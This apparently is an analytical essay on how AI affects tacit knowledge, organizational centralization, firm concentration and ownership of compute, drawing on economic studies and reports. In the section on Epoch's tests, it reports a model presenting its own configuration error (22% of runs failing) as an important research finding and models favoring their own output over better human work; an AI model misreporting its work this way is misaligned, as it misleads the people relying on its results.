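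Learning from notes can be very efficient, because one sentence about a customer's preferences is enough to change how the agent treats that customer. But this learning is again limited by what language can convey. A skill file of 1,500 words holds roughly 7,500 bits, compared with the trillion bits that copies exchange by averaging. Agents can share the file exactly and at once, which people cannot do with skills, but the file contains only what a person or program managed to put into words.

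Hinton and Huszár can both be right, depending on how much experience there is to learn from. Hinton says that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, and they have done so in subjects with billions of recorded examples, even though they learn inefficiently. A factory where a certain fault has occurred only twice does not have enough data to make up for that inefficiency. The engineer who fixed the fault has to write down what they learned, or the knowledge stays with them.

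### The customer-support study

Customer support produces plenty of examples for machines to learn from, and companies record nearly all of them. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support workers who answered technical questions by text chat. The workers' company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during the chat, which workers could use, edit or ignore. Because the company gave it to different workers at different times, the economists could compare workers who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

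The assistant had learned from past conversations labeled by outcome and by whether the worker was a top performer. It could pick up any tacit habits the best workers had, such as asking for an error message before proposing a fix, and suggest them to everyone.

Access to the assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained about 30%, and the quality of their work improved. The most experienced and skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with two months of experience who used the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months of experience who didn't have it.

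Faster typing could not easily explain this pattern, since it should have helped the experts too. Two further findings suggest that the assistant was passing on the experts' methods. The less skilled workers began to write more like the highly skilled ones, and workers who had used the software kept some of their improvement when it broke down, so they had evidently learned something.

The study is early evidence from a single company, which used a model now several generations old and did not assign the assistant at random. The work it covers is also unusually suited to the method, because nearly everything relevant happens in writing and the outcome is soon known. A system trained on the habits of good schoolteachers would have much less data to learn from, because most of what happens in a classroom goes unrecorded and the results may take years to appear.

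Top performers gained little from a system that depended heavily on their conversations. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether companies should pay workers for such data. An employer normally has the right to keep its staff's chats, so the workers had little occasion to ask for payment.

### Buying expertise

AI companies have since begun to pay experts directly. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to write tasks and build the financial models that junior bankers normally produce. That month, TechCrunch reported that Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers, paid its contractors more than $85 an hour on average and more than $1.5 million a day in total.

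Much of this work is setting exercises and deciding how to mark them. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes a test built by OpenAI, which asked professionals with an average of 14 years of experience to design realistic tasks that would take an expert four to seven hours. Other experts and AI models then did the tasks, and a third group graded the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. Experts also helped build Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. One of these covers tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting that take several hours, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the top score, 75.5%.

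These are tests, but training data needs much the same ingredients. Reinforcement learning requires a task and a way to score attempts at it, and experts provide the scoring method when they write a marking scheme. The scheme also puts into writing judgments that a senior banker may have made by feel, such as whether a forecast relies on an unreasonable assumption.

But experts do not always agree on what good work looks like. On the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, the hosts noted that human graders in OpenAI's test agreed on the better piece of work only about 70% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A company that trains on the average of such judgments may get work that most clients find acceptable but few would have chosen, so it may have to decide whose taste to copy.

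Who gets paid depends on how the company obtains the knowledge. A former banker sells hours of work at a negotiated rate, while a support worker supplies examples as a by-product of an ordinary job. A model trained on their work can remain in use long after their pay ends. Other bankers with the same skills get nothing from the sale, although they may later have to compete with the model.

### Rare cases

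Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that the assistant helped most with moderately rare problems. Workers already knew how to handle common problems, and the system had too few examples of very rare ones to learn from.

Suppose a system learns from 3 million conversations, and a worker handles 5,000 a year. A problem that comes up once in 10,000 conversations appears about 300 times in the system's records, but the worker meets it only once every two years, so the system has a large advantage. A problem that comes up once in a million conversations appears about three times in the records, so neither the system nor the worker has many examples to learn from.

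Rare cases are less of an obstacle for current models than they were for that assistant, because current models can read the manual and reason about a case they have never seen. But they cannot get from a manual what people learned from handling the last such case and never wrote down. In some jobs, rare cases are the main reason for employing an expert. Airlines, for example, pay pilots partly for the few minutes in a career when something goes badly wrong.

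### Physical skill

Text is plentiful because people spent centuries writing for one another, but nobody kept a similar record of how people use their hands. The robotics company Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of data showing real objects being handled, an exceptionally large dataset for the field. Reading Qwen3's training text aloud at 160 words a minute would take about 2.8 billion hours, roughly 10,000 times as long.

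The ratio is only a rough guide, because an hour of handling and an hour of speech contain different amounts of information. The quality of the record also matters. A video of a plumber tightening a joint does not capture the force the plumber feels and uses to judge when to stop. Sensors in gloves or tools could capture some of that, and robots can practice in simulations or learn from their own mistakes. The shortage of physical data therefore looks more like an expense that companies can reduce than a permanent barrier.

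Claims about how much AI can now do often leave out work done away from a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He notes that this definition excludes work with physical objects and other people. It also excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

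### Knowledge that forms in the moment

Some knowledge forms only when someone acts, as with Kiesling's thirsty customer, and meetings produce a lot of it. Two departments may start negotiating without knowing which demands they would give up. They find out by making offers and watching how the other side reacts.

Andrey Fradkin argues on Justified Posteriors that much of office work is social coordination, which limits how far AI can take it over. A model may write the report or make the slides, but if a presentation is meant to get four managers to commit to a plan, better slides will not achieve that.

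A recording of the meeting would capture what the managers agreed, and enough recordings might let a model predict how such meetings usually end. But the prediction would not replace the agreement, because the managers are bound by what they said to one another. A program could take part in the meeting, but it would then be helping to create the knowledge instead of collecting it from people. How much this limit matters therefore depends partly on whether people accept commitments made by programs.

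### Knowledge that people keep to themselves

People can also have good reasons not to share what they know. The sociologist Donald Roy, who worked in a Chicago machine shop in the 1940s, found that machinists paid by the piece deliberately kept their output down. They expected management to cut the rate for each piece if it learned how fast they could work. Management could count the finished parts, but it couldn't tell from the count how many the machinists were able to make.

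A company that records its staff to train a model may run into the same difficulty. Workers who expect the model to replace them can avoid using their best methods while they are being recorded. Hayek's point about needing the cooperation of people with local knowledge still applies, even though the company only has to watch them. Recordings that began before anyone thought of training AI are less likely to have this problem, which may be part of why the old customer-support chats were so useful.

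Other secrets belong to employers. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real documents from past or current jobs, with confidential information removed, to help it compare AI agents with human professionals. But the confidential part of a business plan is often the part that took skill to work out. Without it, a model can still learn what a plan looks like, but learns less about how the company decided what to do.

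Companies have a further reason to withhold their knowledge if a model's developer also serves their competitors. A chemical firm might let an AI agent read its process notes for the firm's own work but refuse to let anyone train on them, because the resulting model could help all the developer's other customers. The agent could then use the firm's knowledge without that knowledge becoming part of a model that others can copy.

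### What models lack in one organization's work

The research group Epoch AI has tested how well models can do its own work, which is already digital and which its staff understand well enough to grade. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee. The models had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

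*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task, so 65% was still a failure. The work on every task would have gone back for revision if a human employee had submitted it.

The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that called for judgment. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from but did not pick up the house style. It produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple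 one.

Newer models improved on this within weeks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center, but none of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to correct itself.

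An older study of a much wider range of work points in a similar direction. Fortune (2026) reports that MIT researchers scored AI output from 1 to 9, and that models from late 2025 reached 7, meaning usable without edits, on roughly 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, meaning superior work, never rose above 50% for tasks of any length. Those models are now a year old, and current ones would presumably do better. Still, it makes sense that machines would learn to do competent work before excellent work, because there are far more examples of competent work.

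Epoch's test is hard in some ways, because the models had to get everything right the first time, while new employees can ask questions and learn from months of corrections. Some of what the models lacked may be local knowledge that a few weeks of feedback and good notes would supply. But a lack of local knowledge would not explain the mistake about answer lengths, which a careful researcher from any organization should have caught.

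The division of work between people and machines is also changing. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from the October test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

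## Whether decisions move to the center once knowledge can be moved

A café manager who knows what the neighborhood likes to eat is well placed to write the menu. If a model trained on the café's sales records captures the same knowledge, head office could write the menu instead, or the manager could keep writing it with the model's help. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI will mostly move such decisions to the center. Their mathematical model of the choice shows which facts this conclusion depends on.

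### Ownership and effort

The model has two local managers and a headquarters. In the café example, each manager runs one café, and whoever owns a café has the decision rights over it. The model builds on the property rights theory of the firm, which the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed in the 1980s. In that theory, ownership matters because contracts are incomplete. No contract can cover everything that might happen, or specify how hard a manager should work at learning local tastes.

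The parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then decides how much to invest in things that no contract can specify, such as mastering a popular local cuisine. Finally, the business earns a surplus and the parties bargain over it.

The model assumes that each party's share of the gains is its Shapley value. This is the average amount the party would add by joining the business, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

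Suppose the two managers own their cafés. Each could earn $20,000 alone, while headquarters alone would earn nothing. A manager and headquarters could earn $60,000 together, and all three could earn $180,000. In half of the possible orders of arrival, a given manager arrives before headquarters and adds $20,000. In a sixth, the manager arrives when only headquarters is there and adds $60,000. In the remaining third, the manager arrives last and adds $120,000. Each manager gets the average of these contributions, $60,000, and headquarters also gets $60,000.

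If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager working alone would have no café to run and would earn nothing, so the manager's share falls to $50,000 and headquarters' share rises to $80,000. The total is the same so far, but ownership also affects how much effort each party makes.

### When only the manager can hold the knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat local knowledge as a separate asset, without which the café is worthless. They first assume that this knowledge is inalienable, meaning that only the manager can hold it, so headquarters still needs the manager even if it owns the ovens.

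Suppose learning the neighborhood's tastes costs a manager $5,000 worth of effort. The knowledge would add $9,000 to what all three parties earn together, $6,000 to what the manager and headquarters could earn as a pair, and $3,000 to what the manager could earn alone. With the Shapley weights from before, a manager who owns the café gains a third of $9,000, a sixth of $6,000 and half of $3,000. The total is $5,500, so the effort is worthwhile. A manager who doesn't own the café gains only the first two parts, or $4,000, and won't make the effort, even though it would leave the three parties $4,000 better off in total after subtracting its cost.

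Headquarters would not work any harder if it owned the cafés. It would get a larger share of the surplus, but the return on its own effort would stay the same, because a café produces nothing without its manager's knowledge. Local ownership therefore produces a larger surplus, since it strengthens the managers' incentive without weakening anyone else's. This argument formalizes Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the person on the spot.

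### When headquarters can hold it too

If AI makes the knowledge alienable, headquarters can own a café together with the knowledge needed to run it. The best arrangement then depends largely on two numbers:

- λ (lambda) measures the gain from coordinated use. It is the factor by which the return on a party's investment grows when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only one.
- α (alpha) measures local autonomy. It is the return on a manager's effort when working alone, as a share of the return when working with headquarters.

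In the example, α is $3,000 divided by $6,000, or 0.5. If coordination is the only reason three parties gain more than two, λ is $9,000 divided by $6,000, or 1.5.

Cafés can benefit from coordinating, for example by sharing supplies or planning deliveries together. A headquarters also reduces the number of communication links needed, since connecting every pair of ten cafés takes 45 links, while connecting each café to headquarters takes only ten. Headquarters can also enforce agreements more easily than a single manager can, because if a café breaks one, headquarters can cut it off from the whole network.

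Whoever owns the cafés, a manager gets a third of what the effort adds to the joint total, so only the other terms differ. Under central ownership, the manager gets a sixth of the pair's return, multiplied by λ because headquarters brings both cafés to the pair. Under local ownership, the manager gets a sixth of the pair's return without λ, plus half of the return from working alone. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive if

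λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest under central ownership, because it can then run the cafés without the managers if necessary. When the condition holds, the managers also invest more, and central ownership produces the larger surplus. If managers can achieve nothing alone (α = 0), any gain from coordination is enough to meet the condition. The example does not meet it, because λ is 1.5 and would have to exceed 2.5. The manager would gain $4,500 from learning local tastes under central ownership, compared with $5,500 under local ownership.

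However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. When it doesn't hold, central ownership makes the managers invest less and headquarters invest more, and either effect can be larger. So a chain whose success depends mainly on a forecasting system built at headquarters might do better under central ownership.

A simpler version that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig presented at a workshop has only one local entrepreneur and no coordination gain. Once the knowledge can be transferred, the better owner is the party whose investment matters more. Transferable knowledge therefore makes central ownership possible, but isn't enough to make it better than local ownership.

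### How much headquarters can process

A headquarters that has all the knowledge may still be unable to use it. To represent this limit, the model allows for N managers, each with one asset, and lets headquarters process only K of the N assets. It gets the coordination gain only on those. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

When N = K = 2, this is the same as the earlier condition. AI raises K because a model can read hundreds or thousands of pages at once and search company records for other relevant information.

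Suppose a chain has ten cafés, α is 0.2 and λ is 1.5. If headquarters can process eight of them, the condition requires λ to exceed 1.56, so it fails. If headquarters can process nine, the threshold falls to 1.38 and the condition holds. The table also gives the thresholds for managers who can achieve much more alone.

| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | Threshold for λ if α = 0.2 | Threshold for λ if α = 0.6 |
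|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.49 | 3.47 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 2.17 |
| 9 | 1.38 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.73 |

The change would probably be more gradual than the jump between eight and nine, because the formula compares only two arrangements, in which headquarters owns either every café or none. A real chain that could handle eight cafés would more likely own eight and leave two to independent managers, as many franchise chains do. It could take over the other two as its capacity grew.

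### How much depends on the assumptions

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that a single λ is a strong assumption. It means that coordinating any two cafés brings the same proportional gain as coordinating any other two, or all ten. In practice, cafés that share a bakery might gain a lot, while one that serves a different cuisine might gain almost nothing. The gain also varies between decisions. A chain may save money by buying all its coffee centrally but lose money by choosing every menu centrally. The model can't represent a chain that buys coffee centrally and leaves menus to each café, because the owner of a café makes all the decisions about it.

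The model also rules out coalitions between managers, but independent shops can form them. Many American hardware stores belong to cooperatives that buy goods for all their members, which gives the stores some of the benefits of a chain while each owner keeps control. If AI makes such cooperation easier, managers could get part of the coordination gain without giving up ownership.

The version with N managers also assumes that, unless every manager cooperates, headquarters gets the coordination gain only on cafés it owns. But franchisors coordinate outlets they don't own. If headquarters could coordinate the cafés of any independent owners who agreed to work with it, central ownership would improve a manager's incentive only in orders where the manager joins headquarters before any other manager does. With ten managers, that is one order in 110. For α = 0.2 and unlimited processing capacity,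 the threshold for λ would rise from 1.24 to 12. Central ownership could still be better by making headquarters invest more, but the condition would rarely show this.

The model is also in some tension with its premise, because it is largely about motivating managers and the premise is AI that can do all human cognitive work. If machines can learn a neighborhood's tastes by themselves, the managers' incentives matter much less. Central ownership might then be better whatever the values of λ and α, because only headquarters' investment would matter.

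### Knowledge can also move outward

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied to the paper in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. He accepts that AI could centralize power within organizations but gives three reasons why it might decentralize power instead.

People at headquarters also have tacit knowledge. In a franchise, they know how to market the product and manage the supply chain, while the manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge available to franchisees, they may no longer need headquarters. A restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock in ways that once required a large company's resources.

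AI also gives individuals abilities that used to require whole departments. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. He adds that coordination does not require a single owner. Platforms such as Shopify give small sellers tools for payments, logistics and data analysis, but the sellers still make their own business decisions.

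In the model, these two changes raise α because they let managers achieve more alone. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in the ten-café example, the condition for central ownership fails at λ = 1.5 even when headquarters can process every café. AI that raises both K and α could therefore move decisions toward headquarters or away from it.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig partly anticipate this objection. They agree that codifying headquarters' knowledge can make decentralization feasible, but expect coordination to favor the center when α is low and λ is high. That is true, but it doesn't address whether AI itself will raise α. In their workshop slides, they consider the idea that AI may empower the periphery as much as the center, and respond with evidence that single AI agents outperform complicated groups of agents. That evidence concerns how to organize software, which is a different question from who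 should own a café. It is also from 2025, and large teams of agents now do much of the most demanding work.

Goldfarb's remaining reason is that access to AI may spread quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and by late 2024, 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. He thinks competition among developers and open models could keep access wide, though whether people can get and run the best models is a separate question. He doesn't assume wide access would be good, since it would also help people carry out cyberattacks or spread misinformation.

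Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects AI to make one-person, billion-dollar companies possible. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this as a way AI could increase centralization, while Goldfarb thinks such companies could equally represent radical decentralization. Inside such a company, one person makes decisions that hundreds of managers might once have shared. But if thousands of people start such companies and take business from a few giants, the economy as a whole becomes less centralized.

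### From a firm to a whole economy

Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one firm supports broad conclusions about Hayek and socialism. A company that centralizes its decisions still operates in a market, so its headquarters can compare its costs with competitors' prices, and its customers can go elsewhere. A planner who replaced the market would have no competitors' prices for comparison and no customers who could leave.

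In a 2023 Project Syndicate article, Acemoglu considered the hope that AI could let a benevolent planner find the best use of an economy's resources. He objected that planners may not be benevolent. Stalin had enough information, and he caused the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s by using it to take as much grain as possible, not by miscalculating. Recording and processing more information does not answer this objection about power. Acemoglu also thought that even an all-powerful language model could not use the knowledge that, as Hayek noted, never enters any statistics.

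An essay from the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and philosophy, adds that a planner cannot simply measure the economy, because people respond to being measured. For example, if shops learn that a planning system sends extra stock to places that report shortages, they may start reporting shortages early. The planner then has to predict how people will respond to the plan. Large companies face a similar problem with their own branches, and they still plan even though they manage it imperfectly.

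These arguments are strong against planning everything from one place, but much weaker against a large increase in centralization. A reader of the Cosmos Institute essay pointed out that neither a human body nor an ant colony has a central planner that controls every part, but the body is far more centralized. AI might make an economy more like a body without producing a complete plan. Acemoglu's deeper worry is that a few companies will centralize information even in a market economy, because much of humanity may rely on the same models.

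### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces besides the limits on codifying knowledge that could keep decisions local. One is signal delay. A Mars rover, for example, cannot wait minutes for instructions from Earth whenever it meets a rock. But this argument applies to fewer decisions than it may seem to, since a café can easily wait a second for headquarters to adjust its bread order.

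Contracts between machines would also be incomplete, since programs cannot predict every situation, so an agent in the field might need authority to act when something unexpected happens. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that local decisions may be especially valuable in turbulent times, so centralization might not increase steadily even if decisions do eventually become centralized.

Law can also keep decisions local when central control would be cheaper. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop companies from pooling data, and licensing laws can reserve decisions for a physician or a pilot. People may also prefer a human judge or coach. But a licensing rule may preserve less local control than it seems to. If a hospital chain's software recommends every treatment and the physician rarely departs from its recommendations, headquarters has largely made the decisions the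 physician signs.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as machines improve. That seems likely for technical limits such as delay, but better machines don't necessarily weaken laws or preferences, which could even grow stronger if people dislike the results.

### Retail before modern AI

Some businesses moved decisions to headquarters long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system, based on forecasts of customer traffic, to tell each store when to mix dough, what to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, its co-founder, said that "the manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan."

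Walmart linked its stores to its headquarters in Arkansas by satellite from 1987, so headquarters could see each item's sales in real time. By 1991 it had a system that automatically generated orders for each store and shared the sales data with suppliers. Central managers decided which items each store would stock and in what quantities.

Both cases fit the model well. The chains turned local knowledge into records or rules, increased what headquarters could process, and then took decisions away from store managers. They needed only conventional software, which suggests that more capable systems could do the same in businesses where local decisions are harder to automate. But both cases are well-known successes, so they can't show how often centralization fails.

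More broadly, the four largest retailers' share of US retail sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a group that campaigns for independent businesses. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Across the private sector, the four-firm share has risen much less, by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s.

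Most of this change happened before current AI existed, and information technology is only one possible cause. Better highways, container shipping, cheap imports and lenient merger policy also helped large chains. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies that link heavier spending on information technology to larger firms and more concentrated industries, but successful firms may also spend more on technology because they are growing.

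Market share is also an imperfect measure of who makes decisions. If a chain that lets its store managers choose their own stock doubles in size, the four-firm share can rise without any of those managers losing authority. If a small chain takes all decisions away from its managers, the national figures won't change.

### Fewer layers of managers

Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, found that US public companies reduced their number of management layers after adopting AI. They worked out the layers of more than 3,100 companies from the online resumes of 7 million employees, and found an average of ten. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, cites a survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry in which about 41% of employees said their company had cut management layers in the past year. The survey does not show that AI was the reason.

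When a company removes a layer of management, the decisions made there can move up or down. Suppose a retail chain removes its regional managers, who used to set prices. Headquarters might now set prices with AI, or each store manager might. The organization chart would look the same either way, so we can't tell from the number of layers whether the chain has centralized or decentralized its pricing.

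Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models how far this flattening could go. Each worker takes up part of a manager's time. AI reduces the routine part, but decisions that still need a person, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story, may take up a minimum share of that time, f. However good the AI becomes, a manager can then supervise at most 1/f workers. If each worker now takes 10% of a manager's time, and AI can reduce this to no less than 2%, the limit rises from ten workers to 50. A company with 10,000 workers would need three layers of managers instead of four. If the minimum is zero, one manager could in principle supervise everyone. Farach does not estimate f from data, so the model does not show whether firms have such a limit.

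Older evidence suggests that different technologies move decisions in different directions. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, in *The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization*, studied firms in the United States and seven European countries. Software that gave plant managers more information was associated with more autonomy for them, as was design and manufacturing software for production workers. Data networks were associated with less autonomy for both groups. People who can look up an answer can make the decision themselves, while a connection to headquarters makes it easier to ask for instructions. A store manager can ask AI for advice, and headquarters can use it to follow what every store is doing, so AI could move decisions in either direction.

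Recent theory also gives mixed answers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models workers who handle routine problems and pass difficult ones to more knowledgeable people. If AI is as knowledgeable as those problem solvers, the least knowledgeable workers take their questions to it, and some of the solvers return to routine work. Fewer problems then go up the human hierarchy. However, Knowledge at Wharton describes a model by Mustafa Dogan, Alexandre Jacquillat and Pinar Yildirim that challenges the common belief that automation gives lower-level managers more authority. Counting management layers can't settle the question, because researchers would need to record who made particular decisions, such as prices or hiring, before and after a company adopted AI.

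### Large firms and new firms

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also predict larger firms and more concentrated industries. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) tested the link between AI and concentration in US industries. They measured AI adoption by the share of job advertisements that listed AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, industries where this share grew faster also became more concentrated. An increase one standard deviation larger was associated with a rise of about 8 percentage points in the largest firm's share of sales. From 2019 to 2025, the relationship was close to zero.

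Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which adopting AI has a fixed cost. Large firms can spread this cost over more sales, so they adopt first and gain market share. As AI becomes cheaper, large firms use more of it, but smaller firms can afford it too and start to win customers back. In the model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms have adopted AI. Since about 18% of US firms use it, Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall as adoption spreads.

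That forecast is rather fragile, because US adoption is so close to the estimated peak that a small error could put the economy on the other side. The later data may also miss much of what changed. A business that subscribes to a chatbot may never advertise jobs that require AI skills, and the sales figures cover only publicly listed companies. Not every sign of market power has weakened, since the gap between firms' prices and their costs continued to grow faster in industries that hired more for AI skills.

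Large firms still use AI more than small ones do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), using a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, reports that 18% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% used it. Most firms that used AI did so in three or fewer parts of the business. Personal use may have spread as fast as Goldfarb expected, but use by firms spread more slowly and unevenly.

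New businesses provide the best evidence for his side. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, compared industries in which AI can do many of the tasks with industries in which it can do few. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new firms grew about 20% more in the first group. The new firms were smaller, but there were enough of them to raise total employment in new firms by about 7%. More of them also started outside the usual centers of venture capital. They also cite a study from China, where registrations of small firms rose in places that already had AI patents.

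*Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) found a similar pattern in applications for US employer tax numbers. Between October 2022 and March 2026, applications rose by 46% in professional services, where AI can do much of the work, and by 7% in construction. Applications from businesses that planned to pay wages fell overall, which suggests that many of the new businesses consist of one person. Gallacher could not rule out other causes, such as the growth of remote work, and not every application leads to an operating business.

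The growth in new firms is consistent with the evidence that large firms adopt AI more. A thousand new one-person consultancies might take little business from a company with 50,000 employees. They would still decentralize some decisions, because a thousand people would choose their own clients and prices instead of following an employer's instructions. How long that lasts depends on how many of the new firms survive, and most are too young for anyone to know.

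*The Headless Firm* (2026) suggests that the outcome will differ between industries. It starts from an older theory in which firms stop growing because each layer of management loses some control over the layer below. If 90% of control survives each layer, only about 66% survives four. AI can reduce that loss and allow larger firms. But in fields such as medicine, law and software, codified knowledge quickly goes out of date. Large firms have more old systems that depend on one another, so the cost of keeping everything current rises faster than their size. On this view, AI would favor large firms mainly where knowledge is stable, as it may be in much of retail, and leave more room for small firms where knowledge changes quickly.

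Bena and colleagues classified startups whose products rely on generative AI by how much they depend on other companies' models. About 44% depended on them heavily and another 51% to a meaningful extent, while only about 1% built core models or infrastructure. The founders of most of these firms can choose their product and customers, but another company sets the price of the underlying model and decides whether it stays available.

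## Who owns and can use the fast machines

A startup founder can build a product on one of the strongest AI models by paying, usually by the token, to use it on someone else's machines. The founder doesn't need to own chips or have a copy of the model. A company can also have access to AI in three other ways. It can own compute, the processing capacity (mostly specialized chips) that trains and runs models. It can hold the weights of the strongest models. Or it can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on its own hardware.

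Ownership of AI compute and sales of the strongest models are far more concentrated than the use of AI. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and three American companies sell the strongest models, but around a billion people use OpenAI's products. Accurate figures can therefore support both the claim that AI is available to everyone and the claim that a few companies control it.

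### Chip owners and their tenants

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at roughly 25%, equivalent to about 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most of Google's capacity comes from chips it designs itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Epoch AI attributes rented chips to their owners. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates separately how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025.

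| Developer | Compute in use (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

These add up to about 6.1 million. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world's total, the five developers were using roughly 30% of it. The rest runs other companies' models, recommends posts and advertisements, and does other work. Epoch AI thinks the top developers could take a much larger share within a few years. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the world makes chips.

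It is hard to say whether cloud companies or the AI developers that rent from them have more power. In the property rights theory that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use, the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. A cloud company that runs short of chips might therefore favor its own models when a contract comes up for renewal. But the big developers rent from more than one company. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. OpenAI has also committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, which makes it a customer that no cloud company would want to lose.

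Competitors also rent from one another. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI, whose *AI Chip Owners* also reports that Meta has signed deals to rent from Google and CoreWeave. The ownership figures therefore overstate how much control the five hyperscalers have over which models get trained.

Chip production is even more concentrated than chip ownership. Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A long interruption at TSMC would slow every company in the table, including those that design their own chips.

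### Compute by country

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American owners. That figure excludes chips smuggled into China despite US export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to about 8%. Chinese companies also rent an unknown amount of compute abroad.

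Epoch has also used customs records to estimate where the chips are, regardless of who owns them. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving about 18% for all other countries. Location matters because a government can inspect, tax or shut down a data center in its territory, even if a foreign company owns it. A government whose hospitals and banks depend on data centers abroad has much less control over those data centers.

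China is unlikely to close the gap soon by making its own chips. Epoch expects Huawei, the main Chinese producer, to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. But these comparisons use the chips' rated speeds, and a developer with few chips has a strong reason to use them efficiently.

### Three trillion dollars of commitments

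The hyperscalers are spending heavily to keep their lead. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five large technology companies may spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Mantell and Stewart give a projection of more than $1 trillion for 2027.

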